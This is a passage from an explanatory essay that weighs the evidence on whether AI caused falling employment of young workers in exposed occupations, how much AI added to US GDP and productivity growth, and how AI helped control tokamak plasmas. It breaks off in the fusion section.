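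They rank occupations by exposure and divide them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths, employment of the same age group grew by about 10%. Relative to their starting points, the groups therefore stand at 0.89 and 1.10, and

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81.

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is thus about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 890, but at that rate there would have been 1,100. The shortfall of 210 consists of 110 jobs lost since 2022 and 100 that were never added.

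Almost half of the gap therefore depends on the comparison group, which is a weakness if the two groups affect each other. Suppose each group had 1,000 young workers and AI caused 100 to move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones. Exposed employment would fall to 900 and less exposed employment would rise to 1,100, a gap of 18%, although AI had cut exposed employment by only 10%. A graduate who wanted to program but took a job as a home health aide would count twice in this way. It is unclear how often this happens.

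Several details fit an AI explanation. More experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures. It appears mostly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at supplying written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates offer, than knowledge people gain on the job.

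The same authors call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates", and give good reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, so the sample may overstate the gap in the whole economy.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment monthly. In the year up to its July 2026 release, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, but it also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. Something other than AI exposure was evidently reducing young women's employment that year.

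### Interest rates as a rival explanation

Iscenko and Curto Millet argued in *Looking for the Ladder* (January 2026) that interest rates probably caused the 16% relative decline that the 2025 version of the payroll study had found. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but their main evidence is a commercial database of 238 million job postings that other economists also use.

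Iscenko and Curto Millet thought AI could not have caused the decline so quickly. Among software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of it had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software in March of that year, and did not launch a version with security guarantees for businesses until August. Job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in forty years in March 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in these sectors, against less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

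They also explained why the decline might appear only among young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Each older group loses its oldest members but gains the same number from the group below. A hiring freeze that applies to all ages can therefore look as if it targeted young workers. Consistent with this explanation, postings for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

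This is a strong argument against treating the age pattern as a distinctive sign of AI's effects. But it does not explain why hiring fell further in exposed occupations than in others. Iscenko and Curto Millet rely on interest rates to explain that difference.

The Stanford economists replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than less exposed jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. The paper also found that young people's employment fell further in the most exposed occupations than in the average one, both among rate-sensitive occupations and among the rest.

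Both sides cite a 2020 study of monetary policy by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet rely on its finding that interest-rate shocks hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard, but given its date, the study presumably concerned older kinds of automation. The reply compares the study's estimates directly with occupations' scores for exposure to language models, which is more relevant to the question. However, the estimates use broad occupational groups and do not separate workers by age, so junior staff could still be more sensitive to interest rates than their occupation as a whole.

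In their reply, the authors also accepted that the declines before 2024 were probably due in part to other causes. They had controlled for firm-level shocks by removing whatever changed a firm's total employment in a given month and comparing exposed with less exposed workers inside the same firm. If high interest rates make a software company cut all its hiring by a tenth, for example, this estimate does not change. With this control, the decline among exposed young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

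A start in 2024 makes the AI explanation more believable, because companies had time to adopt the tools first. It also means that the headline gap, which counts from November 2022 and has no such control, probably includes some decline that AI did not cause. Even the control does not remove the effect of a shock that hits some jobs within a firm harder than others, as when a company short of money stops recruiting junior developers but still needs warehouse staff.

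In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the gap had kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% in June 2026. They also reported that, after they improved their data processing, the estimates with firm-level controls were still in the same direction but depended more on how they set up the calculation. This greater dependence weakens their best answer to the critics.

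A single drop in hiring in 2022, whatever its cause, could produce a gap that was still widening in 2025, so the continued widening is not decisive evidence that AI is responsible. Suppose hiring of young people in exposed jobs fell by a fifth in 2022 and stayed at that level. The 22–25 group would shrink gradually as smaller intakes replaced larger ones, and would take about four years to reach its new size. If nothing further has reduced hiring, the gap should stop widening at about the end of 2026. Continued widening in 2027 would be much better evidence of a cause that is still getting stronger, as AI is.

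Government records partly support the Stanford economists. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Tucker of the US Census Bureau, uses data that match employers with their employees. In the most exposed fifth of industry-and-state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because of reduced hiring. Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. High interest rates may have had a larger total effect, because the estimate excludes expected changes. The study also found some signs that trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

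### Was ChatGPT's launch a natural experiment?

A natural experiment is an event that changes one group's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as a lottery does. Many researchers have treated the launch of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. In October 2026, Frank and colleagues argued that it is a flawed one because workers in AI-exposed jobs had begun to struggle before the launch.

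They combined American unemployment insurance claims with employment figures to estimate how likely workers in each occupational group and state were to be claiming benefits in each month from January 2015 to October 2025. This risk is normally much lower in exposed occupations than in others. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and had disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. After the launch, the risk in most exposed occupations levelled off or fell.

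The researchers then showed how someone who looked only at the launch date could go wrong. In simplified form, their regression is

log₁₀(risk) = *b* × exposure × after + *c* × exposure × rate + other terms,

where "after" is 1 from December 2022 onward and 0 before, and "rate" is the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. The number *b* measures how much more the risk rose after the launch in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, so it plays the part of the difference-in-differences effect.

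The estimated effect of AI exposure depends on whether the regression includes the term containing *c*, which allows interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others. Without that term, *b* is 0.261 and highly significant, which would look like strong evidence that AI was causing job losses. Because the scale is logarithmic, this value means that the risk in a fully exposed occupation rose by a factor of 10^0.261, or about 1.8, relative to a completely unexposed one. Between construction and computing, whose scores differ by 0.672, the factor is about 1.5. With the term included, *b* falls to −0.110 and is no longer significant. Both versions include the interest rate itself, so the change comes from allowing its effect to differ between occupations.

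The regression provides little evidence for separating the effect of interest rates from that of AI, so it doesn't establish that interest rates did the damage. The rate had exceeded 3% in only two months of the period before ChatGPT's launch, which means the months after the launch and the months with high rates are nearly the same. Someone convinced that AI was responsible could argue that the interest-rate term is capturing AI's effect. Frank and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and call it the central point, because a comparison that starts in November 2022 will attribute to AI whatever else changed at about that time.

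Much else was changing at the time. Software companies were reversing their pandemic hiring boom, and from the 2022 tax year American firms had to spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years. The launch suddenly made many more people aware of language models, but the models had been improving for years and have improved faster since. Employers also hire based on what they expect AI to do next year, and a release date doesn't show when those expectations changed.

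The harm to exposed occupations began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so something else must have caused it at first, but AI may have added to it later. Unemployment claims show no worsening after the release, which counts against this, but only weakly, because graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined millions of LinkedIn profiles. They found that the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 got fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and that this shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that graduate hiring was broadly weak.

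The two sides disagree less about timing than their papers' titles suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that by November 2022 the relative position of young workers in exposed jobs had already fallen back to about its pre-pandemic level. On this account, the 2022 decline reversed an unusual boom, and the later fall in employment below the pre-pandemic level is what needs explaining.

### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

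If AI is replacing junior staff, their numbers should fall most where employers use it. Exposure scores cannot identify those employers, because accountants get the same score wherever they work. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) instead surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces, about AI use. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and jobs.

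They compared users and non-users of AI chatbots with a version of difference-in-differences that follows each person:

outcome = the person's usual level + changes common to similar workers + *β* × (uses a chatbot) + chance,

with a separate *β* for every month before and after November 2022. Earnings show why the months before matter. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users who had no such encouragement, which an advertisement for chatbots might well quote. But they had earned that much more before chatbots existed. After removing differences that were already there, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

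They found the same decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations that the Stanford economists had found in the United States. But workplaces where the employer encouraged chatbot use had not reduced their young staff any more than other workplaces had, and their overall hiring and dismissals had not changed. This was true even where the employer had also bought a company chatbot and trained people to use it.

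This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause, but it has limitations. About 40% of workers used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so the study compares workplaces with more and less AI use. It would also miss any effect that AI had on all employers equally. If managers everywhere hire fewer graduates because they expect AI to do the work soon, employers that have adopted AI will look no different from those that have not. The records also stop in December 2024, before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 that can carry out long tasks by themselves.

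Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found the opposite in the United States. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised jobs dedicated to generative AI. This method probably selects the firms with the most ambitious plans, so it could reveal an effect that a survey about chatbots would miss. It may also select technology-minded firms that had over-hired during the pandemic and would have cut back anyway.

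### Which findings conflict

Many of the studies that newspapers contrast measure different things. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined whether AI was making it harder for recent graduates to find work. Using the US government's monthly household survey, they looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, so they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They found no spike in unemployment, either in absolute terms or relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

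This does not contradict the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop lowers employment in exposed jobs without raising unemployment. A test for a jump in 2026 will also not detect a problem that has built up slowly since 2022. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, unemployment among new graduates rose by 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026. That is compatible with an ordinary summer for a group that was already doing badly. Fairlie and Wu's result is, however, evidence against the sudden jump in unemployment that some business leaders had feared.

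Findings about the whole workforce are also compatible with the payroll study. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, reported in 2026 that exposure to AI was little related to changes in total employment. A follow-up by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn, which adjusted for underlying differences between occupations, found no relationship. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes both results alongside its own. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in its sample, so even if all of them worked in exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall would equal about 1.4% of total employment. Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas likewise found, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, that exposure was associated with falling employment only among younger workers. They inferred only a slight effect on overall unemployment.

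Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared the same industries across American states and found that where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. Their employment figure does not fit well with the Yale result, which is close to zero. It could still be consistent with job losses among young workers if companies in exposed industries are hiring more experienced people.

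The studies conflict only on narrower questions. The Danish study and the one by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger report different results for junior staff at firms that adopt AI. Differences between the two countries or in the definition of adoption might explain this, but nobody has shown that they do.

The studies also disagree about timing. Tucker finds an abrupt fall in young people's hiring when ChatGPT was released, Frank and colleagues find no break then, and the Stanford economists' comparison within firms shows nothing significant before 2024. An immediate fall would be hard to attribute to AI, because hardly any employer could have replaced junior staff with the chatbot of late 2022.

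Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains young workers' difficulties. Managers find it harder to train beginners they seldom meet, and jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that language models can help with. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, as reported in The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*. The rise was small, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so 64% of it is about 0.4 percentage points. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in the junior share of hiring in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists after they control for remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some link between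 unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work.

Young workers in exposed jobs do seem to have fallen behind, since payroll and government records both show it. Something other than AI probably started the decline in 2022. AI may well have contributed since about 2024, but how much is unknown, and the 19% gap is not an estimate of its contribution.

### Why no model can take the blame

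Even if AI caused the whole gap, these studies could at best support a claim about AI as a technology, not about a particular model. Exposure scores are based on what language models in general can do, so a job's score is the same whether the office uses ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or no AI at all. The "after" period begins with ChatGPT's launch, but it also includes the launch of every rival. The Stanford economists do use records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, but only to sort occupations by how people use AI, so a decline in those occupations is not evidence that Claude caused it. The 2024 Danish survey covered all chatbots together.

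Frank and colleagues call for data that link workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Suppose two similar insurance companies adopt the same claims-handling AI system, one in March 2024 and the other in September 2025. For 18 months only one of them has it, while both face the same interest rates and supply of graduates. If the early adopter's junior hiring falls in 2024 and the late adopter's falls only after September 2025, interest rates become a poor explanation. If both fall in 2022, the AI system is not the cause. With data on hundreds of such companies, economists could estimate the effect of a deployment and see whether it grew as people used the system more.

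To attribute the effect to one model, researchers would also need to know which model each company used and when it switched. If a company replaces one model with a rival's and its hiring does not change, that gives no reason to think the particular model mattered. The evidence that a model reduced hiring is much stronger if hiring falls only after companies switch to it and stays the same at companies that keep the old one.

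Adoption dates alone would not show whether AI caused job losses, because companies choose when to adopt. A company that already plans to shrink may buy AI for that reason, so the purchase would come before the job losses without being their original cause. The most useful cases would be those in which the company did not choose the date, for example because a supplier added an AI model to software it already used. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that workers usually take up these tools gradually, so monthly records of actual use would be more informative than the date a company signed the contract.

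## Economic growth: separating what AI produces from what is spent on AI

Economists who study young workers can compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, but those who study growth have no American economy without AI to use as a comparison. They also have to separate two effects that are both called AI growth. Companies' spending on data centers and chips raises demand, and people who use AI may produce more per hour. Only the second effect is produced by AI systems. A data center adds the same amount to gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces) in the year it is built, whether its chips later run a useful model or sit idle.

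AI causes this spending in the broad sense, since nobody would build these data centers without expecting to sell AI. But the expectation alone is enough to cause the spending, just as some companies lay off staff because of what they think AI will soon do.

### What the data centers added to GDP

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect of the spending with a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. In his baseline, spending on computers, communications equipment and data center buildings stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, actual spending exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but in the model this made GDP only about 0.3% higher than in the baseline. Because that difference accumulated over just over two years, it amounts to less than 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year.

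Imports account for almost all of the gap between 1.3% and 0.3%. Statisticians calculate GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If an American company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP does not change. The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other terms include spending that paid for production abroad. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, with shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. About 1 percentage point of the 1.3 therefore cancels out. He thinks the true import share could be higher, which would shrink the effect further.

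The stock market boom that came with the construction matters about as much as the construction, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Including this spending raises Furman's estimate to about 0.6% of GDP and a 0.3 percentage point reduction in the unemployment rate. This higher estimate also requires judging how much of the rise in share prices to attribute to AI, and the stock market effect could reverse without any change in what the models can do. Neither estimate includes gains from using AI. Furman thinks those have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

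Much larger estimates had circulated a year earlier, including one by Furman. Jacobs (2025), in *Nearly all US growth in 2025 tied to AI*, reports Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, and that the rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. The arithmetic was right, but it did not subtract imports or estimate how much the economy would have grown without the AI boom. Furman said at the time that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more, perhaps enough to make up half of what the boom added.

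Other economists have since given estimates far below 92%. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* quotes economists at Goldman Sachs who put the contribution of AI investment to 2025 growth at "basically zero". Capital Economics, a research firm, puts it at roughly 0.3 percentage points, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). Estimates also depend on whether imports are subtracted. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, calculated that computer spending contributed 1.7 points (85%) of the 2% growth in the first quarter of 2026 before subtracting imports, and 0.4 points (20%) after, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*.

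It is unclear what investors and builders would have done without the AI boom. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on most other kinds of commercial building also fell. In Furman's model, the boom can reduce other investment by raising interest rates. Some of the decline may have been unrelated to AI.

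### How growth accounting works

Productivity gains are harder to find because no one records them directly. The standard method, which the economist Robert Solow set out in 1957, is to subtract the growth that additional labor and capital can account for from total output growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) supplies the figures for American private business outside farming in 2025.

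Output grew by 2.6%. Labor input grew by 1.1%, partly because people worked more hours and partly because the workforce became more educated and experienced. Capital input, which covers the services of buildings, equipment, software and research, grew by 2.7%. Each input gets a weight equal to its share of total costs, which is about 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for capital. The remainder is

residual = 2.6 − (0.6 × 1.1) − (0.4 × 2.7) ≈ 0.9.

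The Bureau uses exact weights and unrounded figures and gets 0.8%. Economists call this residual total factor productivity, or TFP. TFP differs from labor productivity, which is output per hour worked and rises when a company buys its staff better machines. Labor productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025. Of this, 0.9 percentage points came from more capital per hour, 0.4 from changes in the workforce and 0.8 from TFP (the parts don't add up to 2.2 because of rounding).

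The size of the residual, TFP, doesn't show whether AI produced it, because the residual is only what remains after a subtraction. The Bureau lists its possible sources as technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses and "other factors". TFP goes up if a badly run company loses customers to a well-run one, or if statisticians have missed some of the capital that businesses use.

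The residual also leaves out some of what AI contributes. Servers and purchased software are capital, so the calculation subtracts the contribution that their cost would predict. The official accounts have no separate line for AI, so no one can use them to add that contribution back. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* instead estimates AI's effect indirectly, using industry data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP. Its main model suggests that AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became pervasive.

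Because the residual is a small difference between larger numbers, modest corrections to those numbers can change it a lot. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of job growth by about 403,000, or roughly 0.25% of American jobs. If average hours per job and output stay the same, growth in hours falls by 0.25 points and growth in output per hour rises by as much. Estimated TFP growth then rises by 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15 points, because of the lower job count, even though nobody has become more efficient.

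The figures for 2024 changed in this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published TFP growth of 1.3% for the private business sector. It then raised the figure to 1.5% after finding slightly more output, slower growth in hours and much slower growth in capital (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). By March 2026 its tables gave 1.6%. The correction to capital mattered more than the correction to hours.

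### Did AI raise American productivity in 2025?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, argued in the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that AI was boosting US productivity. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarizes his argument. Employers had added far fewer workers than statisticians first thought, while GDP had grown at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter. From this he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He acknowledged that such data are noisy and that a trend takes several quarters to confirm. He also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

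Later figures were weaker. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of only 1.4% in the fourth quarter, partly because of a government shutdown, and estimates productivity growth for the year at about 1.9%. The Bureau's March figure of 2.2% lies between this estimate and the earlier one, but is below the 3.0% of 2024. TFP growth also nearly halved. AI use spread quickly in 2025, but productivity growth slowed, so there was no acceleration to attribute to AI. The totals can't rule out that growth would have slowed even more without AI.

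Productivity growth rose from an average of 1.5% a year in 2007–2019 to 2.2% since the end of 2019, but the rise began too early for AI to have started it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

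Other factors may also have raised measured productivity in 2025. Mint points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, which raises the average among remaining workers. Keynes, in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, suggests that uncertainty about tariffs made companies reluctant to hire. Mint also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of the investment surge.

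Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reads the 2025 figures differently, arguing that capital spending, including spending on AI, replaced efficiency as the source of labor productivity growth. Capital was the largest contributor, but it added only slightly more than efficiency (0.9 points compared with 0.8), and its contribution had fallen from 1.1 points the year before. The Bureau's first estimates of capital for 2025 also divide it into six broad types instead of the usual 90, so they don't separate servers from other business equipment.

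The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the newest figures, released on November 5, 2026. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but it was up 2.1% from the same quarter of 2025, which is about the average growth since 2019. For the second quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave a rate of 1.4% in August, which the Bureau raised to 2.1% in November. Quarterly rates are a poor guide to AI's effect, since someone could have cited official figures in August to argue that AI was doing nothing and in November to argue that it was transforming the economy.

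Comparisons between industries are more informative. Keynes reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis surveyed workers about how much time AI saved them and compared the answers with each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's launch, relative to its 2015–2019 trend. Productivity growth had increased more in industries where workers reported larger time savings. But industries that became more innovative for other reasons may also have adopted AI sooner. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no such relationship across the whole economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

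### Adding up savings task by task

A 30% gain in a few uses can easily disappear in a national total. The bottom-up method estimates how much of it should be visible, starting from tasks instead of GDP:

gain in TFP ≈ labor's share of the economy × share of its tasks that AI affects × share of those actually done with AI × cost saving on each.

Economists reason that if a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 30% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.3% fewer resources. They justify this step with Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that holds for small changes in an efficient economy.

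Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2024. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that using it would be profitable in 23% of those within ten years, and that it would save 27% of costs where companies used it. With an adjusted labor share of 53.5%,

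0.535 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over a whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own assumptions into the same formula that year and got 6.8%. None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them together, so the result is ten times as large.

Both forecasts used guesses about adoption that economists can now start to replace with data. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, give starting values for mid-2026. They put the affected share of tasks at 14%, based on which tasks people use Claude for at work. US Census Bureau surveys found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by size. But those firms use it for few tasks, and not every time, so Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does 10% of the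 work it could affect. They also assume that it cuts costs by 26% to 36% (0.30 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale).

| Inputs | Labor share | Tasks affected | Done with AI | Saving | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten-year forecast | 53.5% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, ten-year forecast | 57% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 | 60% | 14% | 10% | 0.30–0.45 (log) | 0.25–0.38% |

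The last row is a total since 2024. If it is roughly right, AI delivered about two fifths to three fifths of the gain Acemoglu forecast for ten years in about the first two, and his forecast will probably prove too low. Even the lowest scenario from Korinek and colleagues reaches 0.7% by 2030. In their middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks and does 40% of that work with a saving of 0.45, which gives about 3%.

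The inputs for 2026 are still uncertain. Using the 32% from the Census surveys instead of 10% would make the gain to date 0.8% to 1.2%. Another estimate, based on conversations with Claude, gives a saving of 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, or a cost reduction of about 80%. With that saving and the 10% figure, the gain would be 1.3%. Korinek and colleagues prefer the smaller saving because it comes from field trials and companies at the frontier, where researchers could observe more of the work surrounding a task. This seems sensible, though Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in what people believe about AI's value.

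A gain of 0.25% to 0.38% spread over two years would be very hard to see in official statistics, since the Bureau's corrections to TFP for 2024 alone added up to 0.3 points. The failure to find AI's effect in the aggregate figures is therefore about what the bottom-up method predicts, and doesn't show that the savings are imaginary. The method doesn't confirm the savings either, because it assumes that time saved on a task turns into output. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of American executives, reports that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive.

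### The American economy without railroads

The cost saving in this formula depends on the alternative it is measured against, and economic historians have argued for decades about which alternative to use. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated what the United States would have lost in 1890 without railroads, which many historians had thought indispensable. He calculated how much more it would have cost to move that year's rail shipments of farm goods by river, canal and wagon, allowing for slower delivery and spoiled cargo. The extra cost came to only a few percent of a year's national output.

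Fogel argued that without railroads, Americans would have dug more canals and improved their roads. He sketched about 5,000 miles of plausible canals. Each substitute he included made the railroads look less important.

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question in 2016 with a different method. They calculated the cheapest routes between all American counties to measure each county's access to markets, then estimated how farmland values had responded as railroads improved that access. Removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the total value of farmland by about 60%, and Fogel's additional canals would have made up only 13% of the loss. Much of the gap between the 60% figure and Fogel's far smaller one comes from the difference in units. Expressed as income, the loss is about 3.2% of national output a year, moderately more than Fogel's comparable estimate.

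Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later extended the method to manufacturing and found a much larger effect, with American productivity in 1890 roughly a quarter lower without railroads. Fogel assumed that the labor and materials railroads drew into a factory would have been equally useful elsewhere. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that many factories produced goods worth considerably more than their inputs cost, so the country lost that surplus whenever such a factory shrank. Hulten's theorem depends on the assumption they dropped, that the economy is efficient. If American businesses today are similarly far from efficient, the bottom-up method could understate AI's contribution by a wide margin, or overstate it if AI mainly expands activities that are worth less than they cost.

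The size of a technology's contribution therefore depends on what we assume would replace it, and on how well the economy would work with that replacement. The trials behind the AI estimates compare people who use AI with people who do the same task with the ordinary tools of the time. That baseline is reasonable for 2026 but much less so for 2035, because businesses that had never had language models would have spent those years improving conventional software, moving work abroad or dropping some tasks.

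### Why gains may arrive late

In 1987 Solow said that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth later sped up, averaging 2.7% a year between 2000 and 2007. People who expect a lot from AI often cite this delay.

Brynjolfsson explains such delays with the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and their company takes five of them off production to redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 95 while the staff stays the same size, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The company has also produced a better way of working, but statisticians don't count that as output. The next year all 100 workers are in production and make 110 units, so productivity appears to leap. Something similar happened with electricity. As Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee, owners had arranged their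 factories around large central engines that drove machines through belts. Electric power made a different kind of factory possible, but owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it.

An early null result is ambiguous. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) says that a minimal effect should be expected while adoption is low. Korinek and colleagues note that today's muted data fit both a future in which AI never matters much and the beginning of an extreme one. In their model, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one, but up to mid-2026, GDP differs by only a few tenths of a percent across all three scenarios. No plausible improvement in the national accounts would make differences that small detectable.

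The same flexibility weakens the J-curve as an argument. If low productivity growth is taken as a sign of investment and high growth as a sign of its rewards, no result counts against AI. Brynjolfsson's argument that the United States is already moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase" can at least be tested. If he is right, productivity growth should soon rise clearly above its average since 2019, and companies that reorganized early should pull ahead of similar companies that bought the same tools but did not reorganize.

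## Fusion and renewable energy: telling an AI contribution from an existing trend

Fusion researchers can come close to isolating what AI contributes by running the same machine with and without an AI controller, which nobody can do with a national economy. Fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. A fusion power plant would need strong magnets or lasers, materials that survive extreme heat, a fast control system and billions of dollars, and it would fail if any one were missing. Solar power, by contrast, already works, and its cost has fallen so steadily for decades that people can project it and use the projection as a baseline for judging whether AI has changed anything.

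### Shaping a plasma with one neural network

Most fusion research uses tokamaks, ring-shaped chambers in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Conventionally, engineers calculate the currents in the magnet coils in advance, then design several controllers that correct the plasma's position, current and shape without interfering with one another. This usually works, but they have to redo much of it whenever physicists want a different plasma shape.

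Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with a single neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The team came from the Swiss Plasma Center and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wrote a formula that scored how close the plasma was to the desired state. A learning program then tried coil voltages in a physics simulator and adjusted the network to raise the score, a method called reinforcement learning. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, training usually took one to three days. The network had to turn about 90 measurements into commands for 19 coils within 50 millionths of a second, so it was tiny by current standards, with about 266,000 adjustable numbers.

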